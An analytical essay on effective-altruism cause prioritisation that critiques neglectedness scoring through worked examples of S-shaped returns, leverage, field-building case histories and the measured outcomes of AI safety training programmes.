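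Even the size of the global health budget depends on what one counts. The $300 billion figure is much larger than the $39.1 billion of international health aid in 2025, a preliminary estimate from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation quoted in Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). The total is $17.6 billion for 2024 if one counts only what the main donor countries gave directly to health and population services, according to OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026). On 80,000 Hours' scale, extended slightly below zero, these three totals score about −1, 0.8 and 1.5 for neglectedness. Changing the definition can therefore move the score by two and a half points, which is further than a tenfold difference in headcount would move it.

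Redrawing a problem's boundaries doesn't change the estimate of how much good extra money does if the problem's parts are all alike, because its scale shrinks in proportion to its budget. If the parts differ, the estimate can mislead. Suppose a problem receives $100 million, with $90 million going to one part, where S is 45, and $10 million to another, where S is 55. The next $1 million does 0.5 units of good in the first part and 5.5 in the second. Scored as a whole, the problem has an S of 100 and a budget of $100 million, so the next $1 million appears to do 1 unit of good. That figure is correct only if the new money is split like the existing budget, with nine tenths going to the crowded part.

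A rival problem receives $20 million, spread evenly, and has an S of 40, so the next $1 million does 2 units of good there. The rival is less crowded and has the better overall score, but a donor who can choose where the money goes would do almost three times as much good in the thinly funded part of the larger problem.

Real fields may be even more uneven than this. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' framework, found that four of the 76 UK-based animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming. Someone who counted all 76 would conclude that animal welfare was quite crowded, even if they thought that factory farming caused most of the suffering. The essay adds that some climate activists promote nuclear power while others campaign against it. Both groups increase W, although their efforts partly cancel out.

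A donor cannot solve this by defining problems as narrowly as possible. "Helping this person out of poverty" may have a budget of zero and so an infinite neglectedness score, although helping that person does no more good than helping a neighbour. 80,000 Hours guards against extreme scores by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise. *Everything is neglected* recommends comparing only the specific options a donor is choosing between, since any area looks underfunded next to some better-funded one.

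The philosopher Michael Plant made a more general argument in *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis. He argued that we can sometimes reject a whole problem at once if we know something about all its solutions. His example was gun control in America, where he thought opposition was strong enough to defeat any political effort. For the problems that remain, he saw no way to estimate solvability without considering particular solutions. On this view, calling poverty a higher priority than climate change means that the best solutions we know of for poverty are more cost-effective than the best we know of for climate change. He worried that people sort the world into categories and discard those where they see nothing valuable, which discourages them from looking again and finding something good they missed.

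Dickens had made a different distinction in *Evaluation frameworks*, writing that importance, neglectedness and tractability describe problems, not solutions. But his practical advice was close to Plant's. He recommended using the framework for a rough overview and estimating the impact of particular interventions directly once enough is known about them.

If opportunities were spread around the average in much the same way in every area, the area with the best average would usually contain the best opportunities, and averages for whole areas would still be useful. *Factoring cost-effectiveness* suggests that the spreads may be similar, though probably wider in some areas than in others, and leaves their size as an open empirical question. In global health, trials and cost-effectiveness studies have revealed much of the spread. In a young field, donors may know that some projects are far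 better than others without being able to tell which, which makes it harder to find the equivalent of the thinly funded part in the example above.

### Scale, tractability and personal fit

A problem's scale can outweigh its crowdedness because larger problems take more work to exhaust. *Against neglectedness* compares building a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. A thousand people could use up most of the easy tasks in eliminating schistosomiasis but might leave many undone in global governance, where there is far more to do. Similarly, climate change has received much more effort than AI safety but may still have received less relative to what it needs.

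Someone choosing a career also has to consider personal fit, or how well their skills and motivation suit the work. 80,000 Hours points out that the most pressing problem for someone who could succeed equally at anything may not be the best one for a person with particular talents and experience. *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that we should compare pairs of people and causes, because a few unusually effective people do most of the good in any field.

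80,000 Hours gives up to four points for fit, with two points again representing a factor of ten. In the earlier example of two equally large and tractable problems, the field with 100 people scored 26 and the field with 1,000 scored 24. Suppose a graduate scores 1 for fit in the smaller field, which needs advanced mathematics she finds difficult, and 4 in the larger one, where she could become a leading figure. Her three-point advantage in fit represents a factor of about 32, which outweighs the tenfold difference in headcount. The totals become 27 and 28, so she would do about three times as much good in the crowded field.

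Differences in fit this large are plausible, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. But people score their own fit, and they tend to favour what they already do and underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they could become about something new. If the graduate's real advantage were two points, the fields would be equally good choices for her, and if it were one point, she should join the smaller field.

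Personal fit matters most for researchers and founders of organisations, whose results vary widely from person to person, and much less for donors, whose money buys the same work whatever their talents. A donor and a graduate choosing a career may therefore have good reason to choose different fields, even if they agree on every other estimate.

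## Start-up costs and increasing returns in the first years of a field

The first person to work on a problem usually has no colleagues to learn from, no data to analyse and no employer who already does the work. The fiftieth person may have all of these and achieve more. In that case, marginal value rises as the field grows, at least for a while. Comparing fields by 1/W is therefore most misleading for the smallest fields, which get the highest scores.

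In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) expected many interventions to have increasing returns at first. He guessed that in most causes the first $10,000 is spent on setting priorities, organising, or interventions that later turn out to be poor choices.

### What the first workers have to build

*A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) discusses three animal welfare problems on which seemingly nobody was working: the small fish that anglers use as bait, the stocking of waters with fish, and the rodents fed to pet snakes. Saulius had thought of this neglect purely as an advantage, but came to see it as a disadvantage too. Anyone who took up these problems would have to build the knowledge from scratch, start an organisation in which everyone was a beginner, and win support from people who had never heard of the issue. By contrast, a donor who decided that suicide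 hotlines were cost-effective could fund an organisation that already runs them.

These costs depend on how much a new field can borrow from older ones. A commenter expected them to be modest here, because animal advocates already know how to campaign against companies. saulius replied that such campaigns need companies that deal with the public, have some customers who care about animals, and could stay in business after meeting the campaign's demands. He didn't think this was true of any company involved in baitfish or fish stocking. However, advocates could reuse their existing audience and their experience with legislators. Similarly, a new AI policy group can hire people who have worked on other bills, and technical alignment can recruit people trained in machine learning. Two fields with the same number of people may therefore have very different amounts of groundwork left.

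Some of this groundwork is a fixed cost, meaning that it takes the same effort however much research follows. Suppose researchers need 20 person-years to build a dataset, after which every person-year produces one useful result. After 25 person-years they have five results, or 0.2 per person-year. After 100 they have 80, or 0.8 per person-year. The average keeps rising, but the hundredth person-year produces no more than the twenty-first. A fixed cost is therefore a reason to avoid a field that will never produce enough results to justify it, but it doesn't favor a large field over a medium-sized one.

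Specialisation can make each new person more useful than the last. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, in a passage quoted under saulius's post, pointed out that a charity's only employee has to do the marketing, the operations and the work itself. A larger charity can hire a specialist for each, so the fifth employee can easily have more impact than the fourth.

People also have to learn which opportunities are good. *Against neglectedness* points out that a field may need a great deal of groundwork before anyone can find or take the easy opportunities. In a reply to a comment on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, the author gives the example of GiveWell. Without it, a donor to global health would have to fund less cost-effective charities or first pay someone to compare them. The first unit of good would be very expensive, and the next would cost much less.

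William MacAskill described the same pattern in an interview quoted under saulius's post. He said that if nobody had ever discussed the risks of AI and people suddenly realised how important they were, they would have no idea what to do. He thought war between great powers might matter just as much, but people found it hard to name useful work on it. Since others had already built the infrastructure for work on AI, he favoured continuing that work while some people researched what the next major cause should be. The earlier spending raises what the next person can achieve, so this reasoning isn't the sunk cost fallacy. It does make past investment a reason to favour a field, which reverses the usual reasoning about neglectedness.

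A field's returns can also improve without anyone joining it. In 2021 a commenter on the same post placed AI research at the far left of its curve, arguing that nobody was yet building anything like dangerous AI and that papers could only inform more papers. Researchers can now test their methods on far more capable systems, so the same amount of work may achieve more.

Finally, tools, data and standards can become more useful as more people adopt them. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar generates only about 7% of the world's electricity. In an EA Forum post, Feng used solar power as an example, arguing that further spending makes other spending more effective because it helps build grid storage and other industries that solar power needs.

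The solar example is weaker than it looks, because an S-shaped graph of adoption over time doesn't show how returns change with added effort. The shape of the returns also depends on what one counts, as it does with computer chips. Whatever the shape, a small donor would barely speed up the growth of such a large industry.

### Results that are worth little until the last piece is in place

*Against neglectedness* uses the term "clustered value problems" for problems where progress does little good until the solution is complete. Its examples include vaccines, fusion power and the elimination of an infectious disease. AI alignment would be another if any deviation from a perfect design could lead to catastrophe. At the other extreme, each step helps by itself, as when a charity hands out malaria nets. Most problems lie in between. A vaccination programme that prevents 90% of cases of a disease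 does a lot of good, but it can stop only after the last case.

The essay argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to clustered problems. Even if people do the easy parts first, somebody has to do the hard parts too, so every hour of work is equally valuable. This shares the credit fairly once the work is complete, but it doesn't tell a newcomer whether to join. Suppose a solution takes exactly 100 person-years. One more person-year completes it if the total would otherwise stop at 99, but achieves nothing if the total would stop at 60 or has already reached 100. The value of joining therefore depends on how likely the total is to end up close to the amount required. A tiny field is a poor choice if it will stay tiny and the problem needs a thousand people. Votes on legislation can be all-or-nothing in the same way.

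### A worked example of an S-shaped curve

If set-up costs hold back the first workers and later ones run out of good opportunities, the returns curve is S-shaped. A simple example is

X = W² / (W² + 100²)

where W is the number of people in the field and X is the share of the problem they solve. A hundred people solve half of it. The slope is

dX/dW = 2 × 100² × W / (W² + 100²)²

which rises until the field has about 58 people, who solve a quarter of the problem, and falls after that. The table compares three fields with this curve. The last two columns give the average for each new person when a donor adds 40 or 90 people at once.

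| People already in the field | 1/W | Next person solves | Each of 40 new people solves | Each of 90 new people solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.20% | 0.48% | 0.54% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.64% | 0.62% | 0.51% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

The next person achieves about a third as much in the field of 10 people as in the field of 50, even though 1/W rates the smaller field five times as high. The rule works well for larger fields. It correctly rates the field of 50 four times as high as the field of 200.

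Defenders of the framework can reply that the error comes from how people use it. A commenter on saulius's post argued that tractability should already include set-up costs, and *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* similarly argues that the objection mistakes what neglectedness measures. saulius accepted this, except for a completely new cause, where any increase in resources is infinite in percentage terms. He had written for people who use the framework casually, and for fairly new causes he found it easier to think directly about what he could do and what it might achieve.

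The reply is correct but gives little practical help. In the example, the formula gives the right answer only if the person scoring the fields rates the smaller one as 16 times less tractable, or about 2.4 points lower on 80,000 Hours' scale. They could know to do this only if they already knew the shape of the curve.

The same commenter suggested measuring neglectedness relative to the amount one is prepared to invest, which can change which field is the better choice. A graduate choosing between the fields of 10 and 50 people should join the field of 50. A foundation that can pay for 90 people should choose the field of 10, because it can get the field through its slow early stage and onto the steep part of the curve. The two fields are equally good choices for a funder adding about 75 people. A large funder therefore has more reason than an individual to look for neglected problems, provided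 it is willing to commit enough to one of them.

### Leverage

Leverage, the alternative to 1/W that MacAskill and colleagues suggest, doesn't automatically favour small fields. Let W₀ be the total work needed to solve a problem, or to reach some benchmark, and X₀ the progress made by then. They define

leverage = (dX/dW) / (X₀/W₀)

Leverage is the next person's progress divided by the average progress per person over the whole problem. That average measures how easy the problem is overall. Leverage is always 1 if returns are linear, and it falls as people join if returns diminish.

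The S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so suppose the benchmark is to solve 80% of the problem. This takes 200 people, who solve an average of 0.4% each. Relative to that average, the next person's leverage is 0.5 in the field of 10, 1.6 in the field of 50 and 0.4 in the field of 200. The next person does worse than average in the smallest field because the groundwork they need isn't in place yet, and in the largest because the best opportunities are already taken.

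Leverage removes the assumption that a small field must have good opportunities left, but it is hard to estimate because people rarely know how much total work an unsolved problem needs. It also depends on the benchmark. In the example, solving 90% of the problem takes 300 people, so using that benchmark raises every leverage figure by a third, although the next person's contribution hasn't changed. The main problem is that calculating leverage requires dX/dW, which is what donors wanted to know.

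In practice, it is more useful to judge leverage by asking people who know the field whether the opportunities open to a newcomer today are better or worse than is typical for the problem as a whole. Experienced researchers or advocates may have a good idea of the answer, even if they couldn't put a number on it.

### How to choose when returns increase

When returns diminish, a donor can always give the next dollar to the best remaining opportunity and switch when another becomes better, which usually means spreading money across several problems. When returns increase, it is often better to concentrate the money on fewer problems.

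Suppose a donor can pay for 100 people, and two equally important problems have the S-shaped curve above and no staff. If all 100 work on one problem, they solve half of it. If the donor splits them equally, they solve 20% of each, which adds up to 40% of one problem. The gap is proportionally larger for a donor who can pay for only 40 people, who could solve 14% of one problem or 4% of each. Above about 141 people, splitting them equally is better because a single problem would begin to run out of good opportunities. With 200 people, the donor could solve 80% of one problem or half of each.

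Choosing the best opportunity one step at a time can also lead to the wrong field. Suppose that in an older field each person solves 0.3% of an equally important problem, however many people join. The first person in the new field would solve only 0.01%, so a donor who hired people one at a time would always choose the older field. But a hundred people would solve 30% of the older field's problem and 50% of the new field's. The donor should compare the older field's return per person with the new field's average return at the size it would reach, which is 0.5% per person at 100 people. If the donor can fund fewer than 34 people, the older field is the better choice.

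For a real project, this average can be estimated from three numbers:

average return = (share of the problem solved in a realistic best case × chance of success) / resources needed for a good attempt

If a project has a 20% chance of solving 10% of a problem and needs 50 person-years, it solves an expected 0.04% per person-year. Early-stage investors assess companies similarly, by asking how large a company could become and how likely it is to get there. The danger is overestimating the chance of success, and increasing returns make such mistakes more harmful. The donor with money for 100 people should put all of them into the new field if the older field solved 0.49% per person, but none if it solved 0.51%. With diminishing returns, such a small change would shift only a few people.

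Donors also have more reason to coordinate. Suppose ten donors can each pay for ten people. If each donor starts a different new field, they solve about 1% of each of ten problems, which adds up to 10% of one problem. If they all choose the same field, they solve half of its problem. They may not care which field they choose as long as they all choose the same one.

Conditional pledges can help, since a fundraising platform can hold the money and return it if the project misses its target. A donor lottery can also help. Everyone pays into a pool, and a random draw decides who allocates all of it. In this example, each donor would give up the certainty of solving 1% of a problem for a one in ten chance of solving 50%, which is worth five times as much on average.

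saulius drew a similar conclusion for new causes. He advised against starting too many with high set-up costs and suggested looking for gaps within existing causes, where a newcomer can use the organisations and knowledge already there. But he considered this a minor argument, which the value of learning about a new cause could outweigh. Nor did he think people should reject a cause just because they see no immediate way to help. They should ask what more resources could achieve after someone has paid the set-up costs.

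### Uncertainty about the costs

One reply is that donors rarely know where the steep part of a returns curve begins. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem, similar uncertainty makes expected returns diminish even though the actual returns come all at once.

How far this reply works depends on how uncertain people are. Suppose a solution yields nothing until it is complete, and our best guess is that it will take 100 person-years. Suppose also that there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of k of this guess, in either direction. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which is a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, then

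expected returns increase up to 100 × e^(−(ln k)²) person-years

Expected returns increase for the first 62 person-years when k is 2, for the first 30 when k is 3, and for only about half a person-year when k is 10. The reply therefore works well for open research questions, whose difficulty is very uncertain. It is less convincing for predictable costs, such as the time it takes to register a charity and to recruit and train staff.

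When a solution needs several parts, returns can also diminish far more slowly than 1/W implies. Suppose it has three parts of unrelated difficulty, each needing between 10 and 100,000 person-years, with a 25% chance that the amount falls in each tenfold range. After 100 person-years on each part, the chance of having solved any particular part is 25%, but the chance of having solved all three is only 1.6%. After 1,000 on each, the chance of having solved all three is 12.5%. On average, each of the additional person-years adds almost 80% as much to the chance of a full solution as each of the earlier ones. If the problem had only one part, it would add only about a ninth as much.

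In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he would like better models for the beginning and end of a field, where his logarithmic approximation is least reliable. Until they exist, it makes sense to ask which of a young field's costs are predictable and how many separate things have to go right.

### Organisations and whole fields

80,000 Hours replies instead that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across problem areas. A new think tank may need several years to become effective, but a field with forty think tanks probably has some that already are, and the next donor can fund one of those. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns in an established field, but a weaker one when a field has only two organisations, because the field may be no more mature than they are. It may also be nobody's job to provide some of what a young field lacks, such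 as a journal or a shared dataset.

Charities may also stay too small for longer than companies do. As *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* explains, a company with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its competitors. In a competitive market, companies therefore tend to grow until returns stop increasing. A charity can grow this way only if donors notice that expanding would make it more cost-effective and give it more money. According to the essay, this is plausible for the Against Malaria Foundation, many of whose donors compare charities carefully, but less so for a climate research institute.

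The best available evidence on returns within research organisations comes from medicine. Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017), in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, reviewed 51 papers on whether larger groups produce more research for the same cost. Nine of them reached different conclusions for different situations. The table sorts the other 42 by the kind of group whose productivity they measured.

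| Level | Increasing returns | Constant | Diminishing | Increasing, then diminishing | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lead researcher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Research team | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Department | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| University or institute | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All levels | 15 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 42 |

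Increasing returns are the most common finding overall, but nine of the 15 papers that report them concern whole universities or institutes. Across all other levels, six papers found increasing returns, six found diminishing returns and seven found constant returns. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues did not grade the quality of the papers, so these counts are a rough guide. The results also depend on what researchers measured. One of the papers with mixed results found diminishing returns in the number of publications but increasing returns in citations. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues concluded that funders should decide case by case whether to concentrate their money.

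The papers that found a turning point are the most relevant to small fields. Kenna and Berche measured research quality with the British government's assessments and found that each discipline has a minimum group size for stability and a maximum beyond which adding members hinders communication. They put the maximum at about 41 people in medical science, 21 in biology and 11 in economics and statistics. Kretschmer found that diminishing returns might set in at 6 to 12 members. If AI governance and alignment groups are similar, an organisation's returns could stop increasing once it has a few dozen staff, and a field of several hundred people could contain many organisations already past that point.

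This evidence comes from established disciplines, where even a small team can use existing journals, methods and trained graduates. In a new field, some of the first 40 people have to create these things, so returns could keep increasing for longer than they would for a new team in biology.

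## How early work changes the later size and direction of a field

The first people in a field contribute their own research or advocacy, but the journals, datasets and courses they create also affect how many people join later and what those people work on. The returns curves considered so far include only direct output. A field too undeveloped for much useful work today may still be worth entering if a larger one will grow out of it. Field-building means deliberately trying to bring about that growth.

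### A model of recruitment

Suppose each worker brings in g further workers a year, by teaching, writing or hiring. One extra worker today then becomes e^(gt) extra workers after t years. If g is 0.3, that is about 4.5 workers after five years and 20 after ten. Growth slows once most of the people who are willing and able to join have done so. If N is the size of the field and K is the largest size it could reach, then

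dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

Let T be the number of years until a deadline, after which further work no longer helps. The work that one extra entrant adds by then, including their own, is

extra person-years = (N_T − N₀) / (gN₀(1 − N₀/K))

where N₀ is the size of the field today and N_T is its size at the deadline. This allows for recruits whom somebody else would have found anyway. The table uses g = 0.3 and K = 1,000.

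| Years until the deadline | Entrant's own person-years | Total added in a field of 10 | Total added in a field of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 53 | 22 |
| 20 | 20 | 267 | 33 |

With two years left, the entrant does most of the added work, and the size of the field hardly matters. With twenty years left, recruits do more than 90% of the added work in the smaller field, and an entrant adds eight times as much work there as in the larger field.

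In this model every person-year counts equally, as if returns were linear. The smaller field still comes out ahead because most of its potential recruits have yet to join. Recruitment is therefore a reason to enter neglected fields even if earlier workers haven't taken the best opportunities. With no deadline, the formula reduces to K/(gN₀), so comparing two fields with the same K and g by 1/W gives exactly the right answer.

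However, a small field has this advantage only if it is going to grow. A field that has had ten members for thirty years probably has a g close to zero, and a newcomer there can expect to add little beyond their own work. Headcount alone is not enough to tell whether a field is early in its growth or merely small.

A shorter deadline also changes how people should divide their time. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem almost doubles their lifetime impact. Suppose a recruiter gives up one year of direct work to bring in two people, who then need a year of training. If the deadline is ten years away when recruiting starts, the recruits do 16 person-years of work before it. They do six if it is five years away and two if it is three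 years away. At two and a half years they do one person-year, the same amount the recruiter gave up, and at two years they do none because their training ends at the deadline.

When asked about short timelines, the grantmaker said that people often start useful work less than a year after getting involved. But a commenter who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028 guessed that half of those who took up AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter agreed that this applied much less to policy and communications. If so, short timelines are a stronger argument against recruiting technical researchers than against recruiting advocates.

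### How founders shape what follows

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines how several fields began, most closely bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly preferred to leave alone. Theologians and philosophers began working on these questions full-time, and foundations paid for institutes where they could do so. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Government commissions and courts could draw on these people when they needed experts in the following decade.

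They also wrote the textbooks that later students read. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Since doctors had produced no textbooks of their own, instructors used Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and new doctors learned to reason from its four principles: autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. Muehlhauser estimated the early funding at $10 million to $20 million and thought the money had probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. People still disagree about whether the change was for the better.

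Europe had the same medical advances. But according to the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, European medical societies never gave up their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier experts. Early work may therefore have a large influence only where established professions have left a gap.

Training can spread a method as well as recruit people. From the 1970s, the legal scholar Henry Manne ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40% of American federal judges had attended one. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for law and economics programmes at elite law schools, which pressured rival schools to start their own. Early entrants to the field had a large influence on what followed, and their own research was also unusually easy. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled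 getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

Career paths and professional requirements can keep a field growing after its founders leave. The John A. Hartford Foundation, which had spent $451 million on geriatric medicine by 2012, paid for training and research and also helped get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams. Medical schools then had a reason to teach the subject whether or not they had a grant. In law, Somin (2009) emphasises in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* that lasting change needs a supply of trained advocates and sympathetic judges as well as public demand for reform.

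### What the successful cases leave out

Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. We cannot estimate a success rate from his cases, because he searched for them partly in collections of philanthropic success stories, and favoured those that resembled research on AI risk and had good histories available. A field that received similar grants and then disappeared would rarely have such a history.

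He did include two fields that grew very slowly. Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them, had preserved only about 250 people in half a century. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, attracted little funding, and the US government largely left out its founder when it launched a national nanotechnology programme. In both fields, early advocates sought popular attention before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to exclude them. In terms of the model, the founders may have reduced K by alienating the people they most needed to recruit. Muehlhauser was unsure how much this mattered, since doubts about whether either technology could work might alone explain the slow growth.

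The conservative legal movement in the United States is a better comparison, because it first failed and then succeeded with many of the same donors. Its first public-interest law firms, set up in the 1970s, each covered a region and relied on local businesses, which tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention suited them. A 1980 report by Michael Horowitz criticised this approach, and foundations gradually moved their money to the Federalist Society, a network for conservative law students and lawyers, and to a second generation of firms that specialised in particular issues. These newer firms brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them. None of the older firms came close to that record, despite their head start.

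Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) describes this history as trial and error rather than a grand strategy. The book, too, may overstate how effective field-building was. A review published by the Federalist Society faulted Teles for his "determination to tell a success story" and said the contest for control of the law was still rather one-sided.

Fast growth doesn't show that a field's early workers caused it. American environmental groups had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and twelve leading groups had 40 by 1975. Muehlhauser thought this movement had grown mostly through public concern and many small donors, with less help from large foundations than the other fields he studied had received. If a field of ten people grows at the rate in the table, but outside events would have brought in two-thirds of the recruits anyway, one extra entrant adds about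 16 person-years over ten years instead of 53.

The same uncertainty applies to AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits some of the field's growth to the rise of large language models, but says the field would have been much smaller without active recruitment. It cites a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, which asked 329 people to list the four most important influences on their careers. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's field-building team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours itself, by 20%. The work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was named by 11%.

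The survey drew its sample partly from the organisations whose effects it was meant to measure, and respondents knew that a major funder of those organisations would receive their answers. Everyone surveyed was already working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. The survey therefore could not measure how many people attended the same university groups and lost interest, or how many were put off.

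### Training programmes for AI safety and policy

Programmes that train people for work on AI publish figures on what their alumni do next. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of these programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. The table combines some of the figures she found with results from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced mentors; from Binghamton University's notice for a US policy fellowship, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026); and from Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned.

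| Programme | Reported outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 61% in full-time AI safety work within five months | MATS |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | Thomas-Walters |
| Horizon Fellowship | Over 90% of alumni moved to full-time policy or government roles | Binghamton University |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | Thomas-Walters |
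| AI Safety Camp | 5–10% of participants plausibly become safety researchers | Arb Research |

These percentages are not comparable, because the programmes admit people at different stages and define success differently. They also do not show what share of alumni would have entered the field anyway, which nobody has measured. None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part.

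Suppose 70 of a programme's 100 alumni now work on AI safety. If 50 out of 100 equally promising people who just missed a place do so too, the programme added 20 people. If some of those 20 took jobs that other candidates would have done equally well, the field grew by fewer than 20. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on whether this had happened.

Some evidence suggests that a substantial share would have entered the field anyway. In one MATS survey, about 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated may well have found another way in. When a later survey asked how the programme had helped them, alumni mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional contacts 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Better skills increase what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one applicant get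 a job ahead of another. It can still have some social value by saving employers time in finding good candidates.

Programmes can also do a great deal of good through a few exceptional people. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, told MATS that his organisation would not exist without the programme. Average placement rates do not capture results like this one, although the people who can achieve them may also be the most likely to succeed without help.

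In a comment on the audit, MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, said the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. This could be valuable, but it is worth much less than adding a person who would never have joined. If the deadline is ten years away, bringing someone in a year early adds one person-year of direct work, while a new recruit adds ten. If it is three years away, the figures are one and three. Speeding up entry therefore keeps more of its value than recruitment does when the deadline is close.

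Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a difference in their later careers would mostly reflect the programme. Most programmes already have the scores, and much of the career information is public. Individual programmes are probably too small for a reliable result, but several could pool their data. The comparison would apply only to borderline applicants, though, and a commenter who works on another training programme thought the top three participants in a group of 15 often accounted for most of the group's impact.

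### When early choices misdirect later workers

Recruits are worth less if a field becomes so large that it is hard for new ideas to get noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. About 49% of papers were disruptive when a field published 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. The most-cited papers also became harder to displace, as the correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's rose from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000.

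Chu and Evans suggested two reasons. Readers with too many papers to assess judge each one by how it relates to famous work, which encourages researchers to stay close to that work. New ideas also compete for attention, so few gradually build a following. If this is right, the recruitment model overvalues people who join late, because it counts their work as equal to that of the first ten. It also means the early workers' own papers may have more influence than later papers of the same quality.

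The evidence is less clear about cause. Fields usually grow as they age. Chu and Evans also acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that young fields may explore several approaches, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. Size was still associated with these patterns after they accounted for time. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, because a paper that extends a good idea can be more useful than one that replaces it. Most young fields publish too little to have the problems of a large field, but alignment researchers often publish in artificial intelligence, one of the ten largest subjects in the data.

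Central ideas that have become hard to change do more damage if some of them are wrong. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* warns that errors such as the once widespread belief that stress causes ulcers can misdirect researchers, grants and treatments. Topics can also persist for poor reasons. *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* found that researchers kept returning to a small number of chemicals, apparently because others had already studied them, while lesser-known hazards got little attention.

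In the earlier example of a field that starts with ten people, they and their successors do about 5,400 person-years of work over twenty years. One extra entrant at the start adds 267 person-years. If that person popularises a framing that makes everyone 5% less productive, the field loses the equivalent of about 270 person-years of work, which cancels the gain. A framing that makes everyone 5% more productive would double the gain. In AI governance, a poor framing could also be written into early laws that are difficult to repeal.

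Founders don't fully control a field's direction, however. *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports Teles's observation that moderate liberals came to dominate law and economics as it entered the mainstream, although the Olin Foundation had hoped to promote free-market thinkers. The conservative legal movement also changed its central ideas. After decades of debate, much of it at Federalist Society conferences, it moved from judicial restraint to the original intent of the Constitution's framers, and then to the text's original meaning. Its funders had paid for debates about first principles that offered little short-term return, and these debates gave later members a chance to correct the founders' mistakes.

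## Whether spending attracts or displaces other people's effort

Comparing fields by 1/W assumes that other people's effort won't change in response to new spending. But a grant may lead other funders to support the same work, which economists call crowding in, or to spend their money elsewhere, which is crowding out. If a donor enters a neglected field and only frees another funder to leave it, the donor has added much less than 1/W implies.

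Suppose a dollar does m units of good in a field, and other people's money would do c units per dollar if they spent it elsewhere. If the donor's dollar changes other people's spending in the field by φ (phi) dollars, then

total effect of the dollar = m + φ(m − c)

Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in the field (m = 1) and 0.2 units where it would otherwise go (c = 0.2). Each dollar that a gift attracts from other people then adds 0.8 units. If φ is 0.5, other people add 50 cents for every dollar the donor gives, and each donated dollar does 1.4 units of good in total. If φ is −0.75, they withdraw 75 cents, and the total falls to 0.4. The first total is 3.5 times the second, so a difference in φ can outweigh a threefold difference in headcount even when returns are logarithmic.

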